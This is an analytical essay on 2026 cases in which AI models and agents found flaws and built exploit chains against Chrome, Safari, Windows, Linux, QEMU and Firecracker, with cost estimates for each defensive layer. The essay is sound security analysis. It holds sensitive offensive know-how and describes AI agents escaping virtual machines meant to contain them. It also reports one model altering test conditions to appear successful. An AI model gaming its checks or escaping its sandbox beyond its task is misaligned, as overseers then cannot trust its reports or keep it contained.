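Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude*, published on 27 October 2026, describes five attacks that an internal research model built. Software makers had fixed all of the flaws by then, but the model had found them itself rather than working from the fixes. The attacks therefore test finding flaws and chaining exploits, which the benchmarks leave out.

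| Platform | What the attack achieves | What it requires | Date of fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Runs code on the computer, outside the browser's sandbox | One visit to a web page, on a Mac | 20 October |
| Safari | Reads the victim's data from other websites | One visit to a web page | 29 June |
| Android | Copies data from a locked phone | The phone itself and a cable | No public date |
| Windows | Crashes a server over a network | A server that accepts a certain kind of web connection | April |
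| Linux | Gives full control of a server over a network | A server that uses a particular network feature | 15 October |

*Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes attacks on Chrome, Safari, Android and Windows. Only the Chrome attack escaped a browser's sandbox and ran code on the machine. It combined four flaws and, in the demonstration, opened the Mac's calculator within seconds of a page loading. The Safari attack broke the separation between websites, which may be enough for an attacker who wants a victim's email. The other two are little help in estimating the cost of a sandbox escape, because the Android attack requires having the phone in hand and the Windows attack only causes a crash.

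The Linux attack weakens one of the better arguments for layered defences, which was that Mythos Preview failed in April to attack the Linux kernel over a network. Six months later, a newer model could take full control of some Linux servers without a login or any action by a user. The attack depends on a network feature, which limited how many servers were at risk. Even so, the April failure seems to have been due more to the limits of one model than to the strength of the barrier.

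Anthropic also reported 62 flaws to Google that Google had fixed by the release of Chrome 156 on 20 October. All were of high or critical severity, and 13 were sandbox escapes. Five months earlier, no contestant at Pwn2Own in Berlin had attempted a Chrome escape. The 13 were flaws, not finished exploits, but if one company could find that many in a matter of months, flaws in Chrome's sandbox were less scarce than the lack of contest attempts might suggest.

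How much people helped is less clear. Anthropic describes "initial prompting" and "little human involvement" but, as The Hacker News points out, does not say what a person did at each step. This makes the labour hard to estimate, because an hour of expert advice could save a stuck model days of failed attempts. The fix dates, which run from April to October, don't show how long any one attack took to build. The five attacks are good evidence that a model can find and join the flaws in a browser chain, but they are not enough to estimate a layer cost.

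### Whom a layer still protects

Attackers used to take so long to turn a published fix into an exploit that most people could safely delay installing it. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix. In 2023, a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw appeared about two weeks after the fix. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

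The time for which a user is exposed to a known flaw is roughly

*days exposed = days from published fix to installed update − days to build the exploit*

and zero if the result is negative. Take a company that uses Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing updates, which forces a restart on day 11. If an exploit takes a month, its machines are never exposed. If it takes one day, the slowest are exposed for ten. The machines and the update policy are the same in both cases, but the layer has stopped protecting anybody who waits for the forced restart.

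Users of open-source browsers have a further problem, because the fix often becomes public before the update is available. The median gap for Firefox flaws in the Anthropic study was 19 days. Mozilla has since moved to weekly releases, and Google was testing twice-weekly ones. If fixes enter the source code at random times and ship in the next release, the average wait is 3.5 days on the weekly schedule and 1.75 days on the twice-weekly one. Both are longer than the 12 hours that Mythos Preview needed for all eight of its Firefox exploits.

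However, an attacker needs an exploit for every layer, which helps people who keep at least part of their system up to date. Suppose an exploit costs $100,000 (an invented figure) for a layer with no published flaws and $2,000 (close to the Windows result) for a layer that is missing a fix. A chain through three fully updated layers costs $300,000. The cost falls to $202,000 if one layer is out of date, $104,000 if two are, and $6,000 if all three are. Keeping just one layer up to date makes the chain about 17 times as expensive as keeping none, provided that unknown flaws in that layer remain expensive to find and exploit.

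That protection is weaker if the same people neglect every layer. If a fifth of computers have an outdated browser and a fifth have an outdated operating system, 4% have both when the two are independent, but 20% do when the same owners neglect both.

Some products also fall behind on fixes through no fault of their users. V8 runs in Chrome, but also in Microsoft's Edge and desktop programs such as Slack and Discord, and the makers of those other products have to adopt each fix before their users can get it. In April 2026, VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* described a chain that worked against an outdated build of Chromium, which another product had reportedly kept shipping. The Claude Opus models were less capable than Mythos Preview, but the researcher could use a flaw Google already knew about.

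The delay is even longer for firmware, the software that starts a computer before its operating system or hypervisor runs. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in the open-source project behind most server firmware, and warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. Industrial equipment and medical devices have similar delays, because their owners have to wait for planned maintenance or for the manufacturer before updating them.

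Defenders' searches for flaws make the patch gap matter more, because each fix also gives attackers a lead against machines without the update. Chrome's release of 20 October had 353 security fixes. If one in a hundred led to a usable exploit (a made-up rate for illustration), an attacker would have three or four to choose from. They would work only against people who had not restarted their browsers to apply the update.

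Xiao and colleagues think reducing the supply of flaws would be a more lasting defense than racing to install fixes. They recommend rewriting critical components in programming languages that prevent memory errors, and adding protections that block a whole kind of exploit. These measures would also protect people who are slow to install updates, because a flaw that attackers can't use doesn't need an urgent fix.

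## A complete Chrome chain built in six days

Between 2 and 7 August 2026, a researcher at XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, directed AI agents that found three previously unknown flaws in Chrome and combined them into an attack that crossed both of the browser's sandboxes. The work used about $40,000 of computing, and Google paid $250,000 for the result. The $40,000 is the clearest figure for the cost of a whole chain, because most tests on already fixed flaws stop at one layer and Anthropic did not report the computing cost of its five attacks.

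The researcher, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, took the computing figure from the agents' usage logs. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model (Dolan-Gavitt, *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, 2026). With the finished chain, loading a web page was enough to start a program outside Chrome's sandbox on a Windows computer. Full control of Windows would normally take one more exploit, which might add little to the total cost. That step cost about $2,000 in Anthropic's tests on Windows flaws that had already been patched.

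The published demonstration used Chrome Beta, a preview version of the browser. XBOW estimated that the flaws exposed about a billion people who used Chrome on Windows, according to its press release, carried in Chinese by 中央社 as *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026) ("XBOW rewarded for finding flaws that affect a billion users"). Google reproduced the attack and fixed all three flaws. At least one fix had reached users by 25 August, 18 days after XBOW finished, which was enough to break this chain on updated machines.

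### How large the saving was

Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models existed, a team of four would have needed six to nine months to build a full Chrome chain. That is 24 to 36 person-months, or 504 to 756 days of work at 21 working days a month. Six days of one person's work is 84 to 126 times less labour. The saving in calendar time is smaller, about 30 to 45 times, because the old team would have had four people working at once.

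The hundredfold figure leaves out a lot of preparation. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that XBOW set itself the challenge at a staff meeting in January and that its first full chain took two months. The six-day effort must have benefited from what the company learned then. It is also unclear how much help Dolan-Gavitt had in August. The Hacker News names one researcher who built the chain with the agents, but Dolan-Gavitt's account refers to "researchers".

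| Labour counted (headcounts after the first row are assumptions) | Days of work | Saving against 504 to 756 days |
|---|---|---|
| One person for six days | 6 | 84 to 126 times |
| Three people for six days | 18 | 28 to 42 times |
| One person for six days, plus one person for two months on the first chain | 48 | 11 to 16 times |
| One person for six days, plus four people for two months on the first chain | 174 | 3 to 4 times |

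The relevant row depends on how many chains the attacker wants. For someone who needs only one, all the learning time counts toward that chain, so the lower rows are closer to the truth. A spyware vendor that builds many chains can spread the same preparation over all of them. If one person prepares for two months and then builds ten chains at six days each, the average is about ten days per chain, 49 to 74 times less than the old figure. But experienced human teams also get faster with practice, so their tenth chain would presumably take less than six months.

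The difference between XBOW's own two chains is better evidence of a speed-up, because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory of how long such work used to take. Within roughly half a year, XBOW cut the calendar time for building a chain from two months to six days, about a tenfold reduction. Better models, practice and software left over from the first attempt could all have contributed, and the figures don't separate their effects.

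### What the agents did and what people did

XBOW ran separate efforts for each layer at the same time, along with a broad search for flaws and an effort to join the results, rather than asking one agent to produce a finished attack. The agents read Chrome's source code, tested ideas, built proofs of concept and wrote first drafts of the exploit. People chose the targets, supplied context, challenged the agents' results, redirected unproductive searches, and decided which pieces to join.

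The headline of Antipov (2026), *ИИ XBOW самостоятельно собрал цепочку взлома Chrome и Windows* ("XBOW's AI independently assembled a chain for hacking Chrome and Windows"), overstates the AI's independence. As the article itself concludes, the result shows how much AI speeds up specialists but doesn't prove that it worked without them.

The layer costs still add up, but the calendar time doesn't, because agents can work on every layer at once:

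*elapsed time ≈ time for the slowest layer + time for joining*

A human team can divide the work in the same way if it has a specialist for each layer, but XBOW apparently needed only one person who could judge the results from every layer. The $40,000 averages about $13,000 for each of the three stages, including dead ends and the work of joining the stages together. One stage may well have used most of the money, so the average is a poor estimate of the cost of breaking Chrome's strongest layer.

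### Spare exploits

Google already knew about one of the flaws in an early version of the chain, which made that version ineligible for the reward. XBOW had developed backup routes and built the exploit in swappable parts, so it only had to replace the affected part. An attacker could have used the known flaw until users installed a fix.

The spares weaken the argument that fixing one flaw breaks a chain. In the earlier example, each flaw had an 80% chance of staying unfixed for a year, and a chain of three flaws had a 51% chance of surviving. If the attacker has several exploits for each layer, the chain fails only when every exploit for some layer has stopped working:

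*chance of surviving = (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ)ⁿ*

Here *s* is the chance that one flaw stays unfixed, *k* is the number of exploits per layer and *n* is the number of layers. One spare exploit for each of three layers raises the chance that the chain survives the year from 51% to 88%, which is higher than the 80% for an attack that needs only one flaw but has no spare.

Spares used to be a luxury because each one could take a specialist weeks or months. XBOW's $40,000 covered its agents' work in August on both the chain and the backup routes. An attacker still has to find flaws that fit the same place in the chain, and the formula assumes that defenders discover each flaw independently of the others. If one search finds both the exploit in use and its spare, or a design change blocks both, the spare is useless. A redesign like the one Mozilla made to Firefox's sandbox therefore counters spares better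 than a series of separate fixes.

### Two smaller chains

The security company Calif used more human labour to build a Chrome chain that got less far. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes how three people worked part-time for three months with Gemini, Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Their chain used five flaws, and Google paid them a total of $117,000 for it. It was not a full chain because it ended in the graphics process, which has more rights than the renderer but is still restricted.

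If part-time means half-time, Calif spent about 4.5 person-months. It estimates that top security firms used to need six to twelve months of full-time work for the same result. For a team of three, that would be 18 to 36 person-months, or four to eight times as much labour. That ratio is far below a hundredfold and close to the lower rows of the XBOW table, which makes sense because Calif's three months included learning how to do it.

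Finding the flaws took about a third of Calif's time. The team found the first in early March and the rest about a month later. It had renderer exploits within another two weeks and demonstrated the whole chain at the start of May, then worked on and off until early June to raise its reliability to nearly 100%. Joining exploits and making them reliable can take as long as finding the flaws, even with AI doing most of the tuning.

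Hacktron, another security company, produced the cheapest of the three results, but against a much weaker target. Its *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026) reports $2,283 in computing costs and about 20 hours of human guidance over a week in April. Mohan Pedhapati, the company's chief technology officer, guided the model, according to Paganini's *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* (2026). The exploit used two flaws that Google had already fixed. The target, a copy of Chrome inside another company's program, was nine major versions out of date and had its outer sandbox turned off.

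| Case | Flaws | Barriers crossed | Time and labour | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW, August 2026 | Three, previously unknown | Both of Chrome's sandboxes | Six days; one lead researcher | $40,000 in computing; $250,000 reward |
| Calif, March to June 2026 | Five | The inner sandbox, then into a second restricted process | Three months; three people part-time | $117,000 in rewards |
| Hacktron, April 2026 | Two, already fixed | The inner sandbox of an outdated version | One week; about 20 hours | $2,283 in computing |

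Hacktron's total includes many failed attempts. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried 27 failed approaches before finding one that worked, and most of the computing went toward choosing a flaw. It lost track of what it had already tried, guessed when it could have checked, and once changed the test conditions so that it could appear to succeed. Pedhapati eventually chose a flaw for it.

Calif also tried Ladybird, a new browser that doesn't yet have comparable layers. In *RCE in Ladybird*, Dang and Duong (2026) report that Claude found a flaw and wrote a working exploit within a few hours. They put the equivalent for Chrome at "months of work by a specialist team", and that was only for control of a renderer still inside its sandbox. By August, XBOW's agents had crossed both sandboxes in six days. The models and people were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that Chrome's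 layers still add a good deal of time and money to an attack, though far less than they did in April.

### The cost in money

The saving in money is smaller than the saving in labour, because the attacker now has to pay for computing. Hacktron valued its 20 hours of guidance at $4,000, or $200 an hour. At that rate and eight hours a day, XBOW's old baseline of 24 to 36 person-months would cost about $810,000 to $1.2 million. Six days of one person's time costs $9,600, which brings the total for the August chain to about $50,000, making it 16 to 24 times cheaper than the old baseline.

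Adding two months of one person's work on the first chain brings the total to about $117,000 and reduces the saving to a factor of seven to ten. That total excludes any computing for those two months. Computing is about four fifths of the $50,000, compared with just over a third of Hacktron's $6,283. If that is typical, the price of a chain will depend less on specialists' salaries and more on what AI companies charge.

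Google's $250,000 reward can now cover the cost of building a full chain. Under XBOW's baseline, a chain built by hand would have cost three to five times the reward, so it was hardly worth building one for the reward alone. The August chain cost about a fifth of the reward. The $250,000 bought a whole chain in 2026, but SecurityWeek describes an earlier award of the same amount for a Chrome sandbox escape that a researcher reported in April 2025. That exploit worked 70% to 80% of the time and did not include taking over the renderer.

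### How much weight the figures can bear

XBOW sells this kind of testing, so it has a reason to present the result as fast and cheap. Its press release also includes praise from an executive at OpenAI, which sells the model. Google has no stake in XBOW's sales, and it confirmed the flaws, fixed them and paid. It credited Dolan-Gavitt with two of the three in its release notes. It is therefore well established that the chain exists, but the six days, the $40,000 and the old baseline all come from XBOW.

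The baseline is the weakest of these because it was estimated from memory, without records. Calif's estimate of half a year to a year supports it, but Calif is also promoting its skill with AI. At the RAND study's median of 22 days from a usable flaw to a working exploit, three exploits made one after another would take only 66 days. That excludes the time needed to find the flaws and chain the exploits together, and RAND's exploits covered many products and predate Chrome's inner sandbox. Even if XBOW's baseline is double what it should be, the August work alone still took about a fiftieth of the labour.

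Unpublished failures could matter more. Companies announce the attempts that win $250,000 and have little reason to describe those that produced nothing. The average cost of a successful chain is

*cost per chain = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success*

If only one attempt in four succeeds (an invented rate) and each attempt costs $50,000, a working chain costs $200,000, and the new method is only four to six times cheaper than the baseline. At one in five, the reward would barely cover the cost. A fair comparison would also include the cost of human teams that worked for months and found nothing, so counting failures doesn't necessarily favour the old method.

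*Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) is a rare record of an attempt that fell short. An AI agent running Kimi K3, a Chinese model, worked for five days on Apple's macOS, starting from a known flaw. It gained partial control but not the full control it was meant to gain. The target and the model both differed from XBOW's, so the result can't be used to estimate XBOW's failure rate. The Hacker News reported a second Chrome escape later in October, by Anthropic's unreleased model, which makes it less likely that XBOW was simply lucky.

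The need for expert direction is harder to dismiss. In its press release, XBOW credits its decades of experience in attacking software as well as the model. Its award was also the first for a full chain under the rules Google introduced in April. If a chain required only a public model and $40,000, somebody else would probably have collected $250,000 before August, although earlier models may not have been good enough.

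Calif's staff also had to choose what information the models saw and check each suspected flaw themselves. When they left Claude to make the renderer exploit work in the real browser on its own, it stayed stuck until they gave it a hint of a few words, and then it solved the problem at once. Learning enough to give such a hint may take years.

However, the work may now require less specialised skill. Quang Luong, who found all of Calif's flaws, had almost no background in browser research when the project began. An attacker who once had to recruit four browser specialists may now need only one or two good security researchers, who are far more common.

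## Virtual machines tested against AI systems

Engineers generally consider virtual machines harder to escape than browser sandboxes, and many companies now rely on virtual machines to contain code written by AI agents. In August 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a virtual machine on an ordinary Linux computer but failed to escape from Firecracker, Amazon's minimal hypervisor. By November researchers had broken out of Firecracker too, through the Linux kernel underneath it.

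### Why engineers trust virtual machines more

Programs in separate containers share one operating system kernel, so a single usable flaw in that kernel can let any of them escape. A browser's renderer has fewer rights than most programs in containers, but it also runs on the user's own kernel. The system inside a virtual machine, called the guest, has its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still controls only the guest, and the processor enforces the boundary around it. Unikraft's *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine* calls virtual machines the strongest widely available isolation, though Unikraft sells small virtual machines and so has an interest in the claim.

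The cloud company Vercel (2026) trusts virtual machines much more than containers. Its Sandbox product runs each customer's code in a container inside a Firecracker virtual machine. Vercel's engineers assume that a hostile customer already controls both the container and the guest kernel, and rely on the virtual machine to protect everyone else. When Vercel offered rewards for escapes in August, it excluded any that got out of the container but not the virtual machine.

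### General-purpose and minimal hypervisors

On Linux, two pieces of software usually share the hypervisor's work. KVM, part of the host's kernel, runs the guest on the processor. A separate program simulates the hardware the guest expects, such as a disk and a network card. QEMU was long the standard choice for this program (Wilhelm, 2021), and Firecracker is one of several newer alternatives. Each virtual machine runs on the host like any other program.

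QEMU simulates many kinds of hardware so that it can run almost any operating system, while Firecracker supports only the few devices that a cloud workload needs. A hostile guest can send data to every simulated device, so each extra device gives it more code to attack. If flaws are equally common in both programs' code, Firecracker has far fewer for an attacker to exploit. Firecracker is also written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors.

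Firecracker has a further layer called the jailer. This small program sets up a restricted environment and gives up its privileges before starting Firecracker, according to antiTree's *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (2026). An attacker who takes over Firecracker therefore has few rights on the host and needs another exploit. In 2026, Amazon fixed a flaw in the jailer itself that affected only machines with ARM processors.

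These layers protect only one of the two main ways out. An attacker can go through the program that simulates the hardware and then escape its restrictions, or attack the host's kernel directly from the guest. The cheaper route sets the price:

*cost of escape = the smaller of (program + its restrictions) and (host kernel)*

Suppose the program and its restrictions each cost $60,000 to break, and attacking the kernel instead costs $200,000 (all invented figures). The cheapest escape is through the program and its restrictions, for $120,000. If a minimal program costs five times as much to break, that route rises to $360,000, so the attacker switches to the kernel and pays $200,000, only two thirds more than before.

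### The flaw that Mythos Preview could not exploit

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a memory-corruption flaw in a production hypervisor written in a memory-safe language. The model could not turn the flaw into a working exploit, and Anthropic did not name the product.

The virtual machine monitor was probably Firecracker. AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a memory-corruption flaw in Firecracker and appeared on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. The vulnerability database GCVE credits Anthropic with finding the flaw. The identification is an inference from the matching date, finder and kind of flaw.

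Amazon fixed the Firecracker flaw in versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1. An attacker with full control of the guest might have been able to use it to crash Firecracker, or possibly to run code on the host if further conditions held. A crash alone would do little harm, because each virtual machine runs in its own copy of Firecracker, so the attacker would mostly be shutting down their own machine.

The model had succeeded against Firefox that spring, so its failure here is consistent with a minimal hypervisor being a harder target than a JavaScript engine. But the failure involved a single flaw, which may have been useless to any attacker.

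### Three rounds against QEMU

AI developers reported in 2026 that agents had left their test environments (The Stack, *Vercel puts 1m on the table for hackers to escape its sandbox*). Those reports led an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits to test the virtual machine he would normally have used to contain an agent. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes the attempt by GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI's specialised security model, to escape it.

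The target was a QEMU and KVM virtual machine on Dinaburg's development computer, which ran Debian 12, an older version of Linux that changes slowly but still gets security updates. The agent could do anything inside the guest, and its goal was to read a particular file on the host. Dinaburg started the agent outside the virtual machine and gave it a remote login to the guest, because escape attempts were likely to crash the guest. This made cheating possible, but Dinaburg could check any finished exploit for it.

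After each success Dinaburg brought the software further up to date and let the agent try again.

| State of the host | Flaws the agent used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 12 with an outdated kernel | One, public for a few weeks | Host froze after about an hour |
| Debian 12 with all the updates it offered | Two, both already known to developers | Escape |
| Newest QEMU, rebuilt with only the necessary features | Three unknown, one fixed but missing from Debian's kernel | Escape |
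| Firecracker | None that worked | Host crashed, no escape |

Dinaburg counts the first round as an escape, but the exploit froze the computer before finishing, so the test produced two completed escapes. The agent had built the exploit from the 16-year-old flaw for which Google paid $250,000. Dinaburg had no doubt that the exploit would have worked after some revision, which is plausible.

In the second round, Dinaburg had installed every kernel update that Debian 12 offered, but the host was still vulnerable. Debian had not yet fixed one of the two flaws, although it was public. Developers had repaired the other without recognising it as a security problem, so nobody had given Debian's maintainers a reason to hurry. The patch gap for a fix like that can last for years. An AI system can tell from the code what a change repaired, even if nobody labelled it a security fix.

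Only the third round required previously unreported flaws. At least one of them, in QEMU, was still unfixed when Dinaburg published the result, though QEMU's maintainers had received a report. The chain also relied on an older flaw whose fix had never reached Debian's kernel.

The agent worked for about 12 hours, which tl;dr sec's *VMs won't contain Cyber-capable Agents, AWS AI Security Analyst, Decompilers vs LLMs* takes as the total for all three rounds. The agent dropped several failed approaches. A Linux access control system had blocked one of them, an attack on another program. Dinaburg's main job was to restart the computer by hand when it froze. He did not know that his computer had the networking library the agent attacked in the second round. XBOW's Chrome project needed much more direction from people.

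The test can't show how much labour the agent saved, because there is no comparable human effort on the same machine. It does show that someone with access to this model could escape from a well-maintained QEMU machine with at most a few hours of attention and little knowledge of hypervisors.

### From one desktop to the cloud

The result comes from one tester and one host, but *QEMU and UTM Escape* (Ryan A., 2026) describes another QEMU escape, which Calif built in April by pairing AI models with human experts. Together, the two cases make it unlikely that Dinaburg's computer was unusually weak. Dinaburg had turned off its protections against processor flaws, but the agent tried to exploit this and could not get reliable results, so it did not affect the outcome.

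Cornelißen (2026) raises three other objections in *Die VM hält den Agenten nicht auf* ("The VM does not stop the agent"). OpenAI had deliberately lowered the model's safeguards, Dinaburg had told it to escape, and nobody interfered for 12 hours while it repeatedly crashed the host. The first two matter to a company worried that its own coding agent might leave its VM without being told to, but they matter much less for the cost of an attack, because an attacker would also want a model without safeguards and would tell it to escape.

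The crashes are more important, because a cloud provider would notice if a server froze several times in one night and would probably investigate the customer who had been using it. An attacker who has to develop an exploit on the provider's own servers therefore gets very few tries. But anyone can download QEMU, Linux and Firecracker and crash a private copy as often as necessary. An attacker can't copy the provider's exact configuration, its private changes to the software or its monitoring, so a finished exploit is less likely to work on the first real attempt.

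QEMU is also common in data centres, and Ryan A. describes it as the basis of most Linux virtualization and part of many cloud platforms. A small hosting company that runs a standard Linux distribution and packages may not be much better protected than Dinaburg's desktop. The largest providers use smaller or custom hypervisors and employ people to attack those hypervisors. Dinaburg did not test any of these providers' systems.

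The agent's failure to escape Firecracker in Dinaburg's test is weaker evidence than its successful escapes. A single escape proves that escape is possible, but a failure doesn't prove it impossible, because an agent that succeeds half the time also fails half the time. OpenAI's next security model also scored about 50% higher on ExploitGym, so the agent that failed was soon outdated. Dinaburg still recommends stripped-down software such as Firecracker, along with Linux versions that deliver fixes quickly. The second recommendation has stronger support, since every chain in the test used at least one flaw that developers already knew about.

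### Firecracker's escape route through the kernel

A better test of Firecracker had already begun on 18 August, when Vercel opened a two-week challenge offering up to $50,000 per report from a $1 million pool. Vercel's chief technology officer had first tried an AI model that anyone can download, with no safeguards. The model studied the guest's kernel and built its own test machine but did not escape.

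Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai did better. In *PwnEscape*, Yibelo reports finding a serious flaw within three days, using an experimental research system that automates part of the work. It is unclear how much AI contributed, so the three days are poor evidence of what a model can do by itself. The flaw was in the host's Linux kernel but outside KVM. It was the only finding in Vercel's final tally with the highest severity rating.

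*PwnEscape* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Yibelo used the flaw to leak host memory on Vercel's live service, but gained full control of a host only in their own laboratory. A leak alone can be serious, because a shared host's memory may hold other customers' data.

Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, confirmed the zero-day on 3 October. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) puts the reward at $50,000, citing another outlet. Google's kvmCTF pays more, but this flaw would not have qualified because it lies outside KVM. kvmCTF's rewards therefore can't be used as the price of escaping a virtual machine that uses KVM.

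pwn.ai published the flaw on 15 October. In early November it used the same flaw to escape from Firecracker and run code with full control of the host, as OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026) ("Escape from the Firecracker virtual environment") reported on 8 November. That was 74 days after Dinaburg's post and 82 days after Vercel's challenge opened. The work itself may have taken much less time, because the researchers were also coordinating repairs with software makers.

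iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* describes the flaw as undercutting layered sandboxing. It did so by avoiding most of the layers. Firecracker's small size doesn't protect the kernel below it, and the jailer relies on that same kernel to enforce its restrictions. In the formula for the two routes, Amazon's engineers had made the first route expensive and pwn.ai took the second.

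Firecracker still did better than QEMU. One model escaped from the QEMU machine within hours, whereas the published escape from Firecracker needed a critical kernel flaw and a team of specialists. By November that flaw was also public, so the attack threatened only hosts without the fix. Yibelo says Vercel had moved quickly to protect its customers, started its own research into the flaw and warned other affected providers.

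Vercel had also planned for hostile code that reaches something valuable over the network without defeating the hypervisor, so it checks network connections on the host, outside the virtual machine. Cornelißen likewise considers the network the more important boundary and advises keeping real passwords and access keys out of any environment where an agent runs. Yibelo's team also found a way past Vercel's network controls and reported it separately.

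## What the cases have in common and where layer costs are heading

Ten attacks and tests from 2026 can be the basis for a forecast. In the table, a flaw is "new" if the attackers or their model found it themselves.

| Case | Layers crossed | Flaws | Defences active | Human labour | Computing cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Firefox test, April | JavaScript engine only | Already reported | No process sandbox | Unknown | Unknown | 181 exploits, with repeats |
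| Hacktron's Chrome exploit, April | Inner sandbox | Two, already fixed | Outer sandbox off, version outdated | About 20 hours | $2,283 | Ran code |
| Edge at Pwn2Own, May | Renderer and browser sandbox | Four, new | All default defences | Unknown | Unknown | $175,000 prize |
| ESX at Pwn2Own, May | Hypervisor | One, new | All default defences | Unknown | Unknown | $200,000 prize |
| Calif's Chrome chain, March to June | Inner sandbox, then a second restricted process | Five, new | Standard | Three people, part-time, three months | Unknown | $117,000 in rewards |
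| Anthropic's Windows test, June | Kernel, from a user account | Already fixed | Kernel protections on | Test set-up | $15,700 | Full control through 8 of 21 flaws |
| XBOW's Chrome chain, August | Both browser sandboxes | Three, new | Standard | One lead researcher for six days, after months of preparation | $40,000 | $250,000 reward |
| QEMU escape, August | Hypervisor | Three new, one already fixed elsewhere | Most; processor protections off | A few hours at most | Unknown | Reached the host |
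| Anthropic's Chrome chain, October | Browser sandbox | Four, new | Standard | "Little", according to Anthropic | Unknown | Ran code on a Mac |
| Firecracker escape, November | Hypervisor, through the host's kernel | One, public by then | Host without the fix | A team of specialists | Unknown | Full control of the host |

The computing cost is known for only three of the ten cases, and only XBOW's $40,000 covered both finding new flaws and getting through every browser layer. Any forecast of what full chains will cost therefore starts from a single figure, supplied by a company that sells this kind of work.

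The three attacks that fully escaped a browser's sandbox each needed three or four flaws, while the hypervisor escapes needed one to four. A virtual machine may be harder to escape than a browser, but much of its protection can rest on one strong barrier, so one powerful flaw can be enough.

People chose the targets and judged the results in nearly every case, but the time they spent ranged from a few hours to several person-months. The attackers could also practise in private, and none had to develop an exploit on a live system whose owner was trying to stop them. The table is therefore evidence about the sum of layer costs, but it shows little about the chance of getting through every layer in one try.

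### Cheap layers and expensive ones

Chrome's renderer, including the sandbox inside it, has become easy to break. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes how GPT-5.6-Cyber found two new flaws that together bypassed this inner sandbox. In July, Hacktron gave three models the published fixes for Chrome's JavaScript engine. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, built a working renderer exploit, according to ThreatCluster's *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra Constructs Chrome Exploit Chain* (2026).

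The operating system's kernel is also cheap to exploit for an attacker who already has an ordinary account on the machine. An exploit cost about $2,000 in computing for patched Windows flaws and under $1,300 for new Linux ones. Those prices don't apply to an attacker inside a browser sandbox or a virtual machine, who can reach much less of the kernel.

The outer browser sandbox probably accounts for most of the cost of a browser chain. Suppose the renderer exploit cost XBOW $5,000, about twice what Hacktron paid for one against an old version. This is a guess, because XBOW's total isn't broken down. The remaining $35,000 would then have covered the outer sandbox, backup routes, dead ends and joining the stages. Even if breaking the renderer became free, the chain would be only an eighth cheaper. For virtual machines, the expensive part to break is a minimal hypervisor or the part of the host's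 kernel that a guest can reach.

### One model against every layer

It is doubtful that layers fail independently when a single model can attack all of them, because an improvement in that model can make several layers easier to exploit at once. Cheng and colleagues found that Claude Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on all three groups of ExploitGym targets: Chrome's JavaScript engine, the Linux kernel and other open-source projects.

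As a rough illustration, if each of three layers were an ExploitGym task picked at random, Claude Opus 4.6 would get through all three about once in 215,000 tries, based on its published success rate. Mythos Preview would do so about once in 187 tries, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber about once in nine. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, a roughly tenfold rise in the success rate on a single task makes passing all three more than a thousand times as likely. Real layers are harder because the ExploitGym testers turned most defences off, but gains would still multiply across layers.

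Multiplying per-layer success rates may be reasonable if the attacker's model is known, but defenders usually don't know it. If half of all attackers used Opus 4.6 and half used GPT-6 Cyber, the average success rate per layer would be 25%, which multiplies to 1.6% for three layers. The true figure would be 5.7%, because the better model accounts for almost every success.

A stronger model also lowers the cost of breaking every layer on the day it is released, so defenders can't count on one barrier holding while they repair another. Using different kinds of layers still helps somewhat, since the agent that escaped from QEMU in August failed against Firecracker.

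### How fast AI gets cheaper

The research group Epoch AI tracks the price of a fixed level of AI performance. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that this price is falling about 13-fold a year, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives the same rate as a fall of 47% a quarter since 2023.

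How fast prices fall depends on the subject and on how new the ability is. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The price of a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

None of the five benchmarks involves exploits, so applying the rate to a Chrome chain is speculative. The 13-fold figure may be too low for two reasons. First, prices should fall fastest when an ability is new, and building a Chrome chain was new for public models in August 2026. Second, a computer can check whether an exploit works, as it can check a mathematical result. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and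 mathematics, where automatic checking makes training easier.

The fourth measure showed no acceleration, though the data are limited. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Of the four measures, it is the closest to an attack in which each failure counts against the attacker.

### Longer tasks and stronger models

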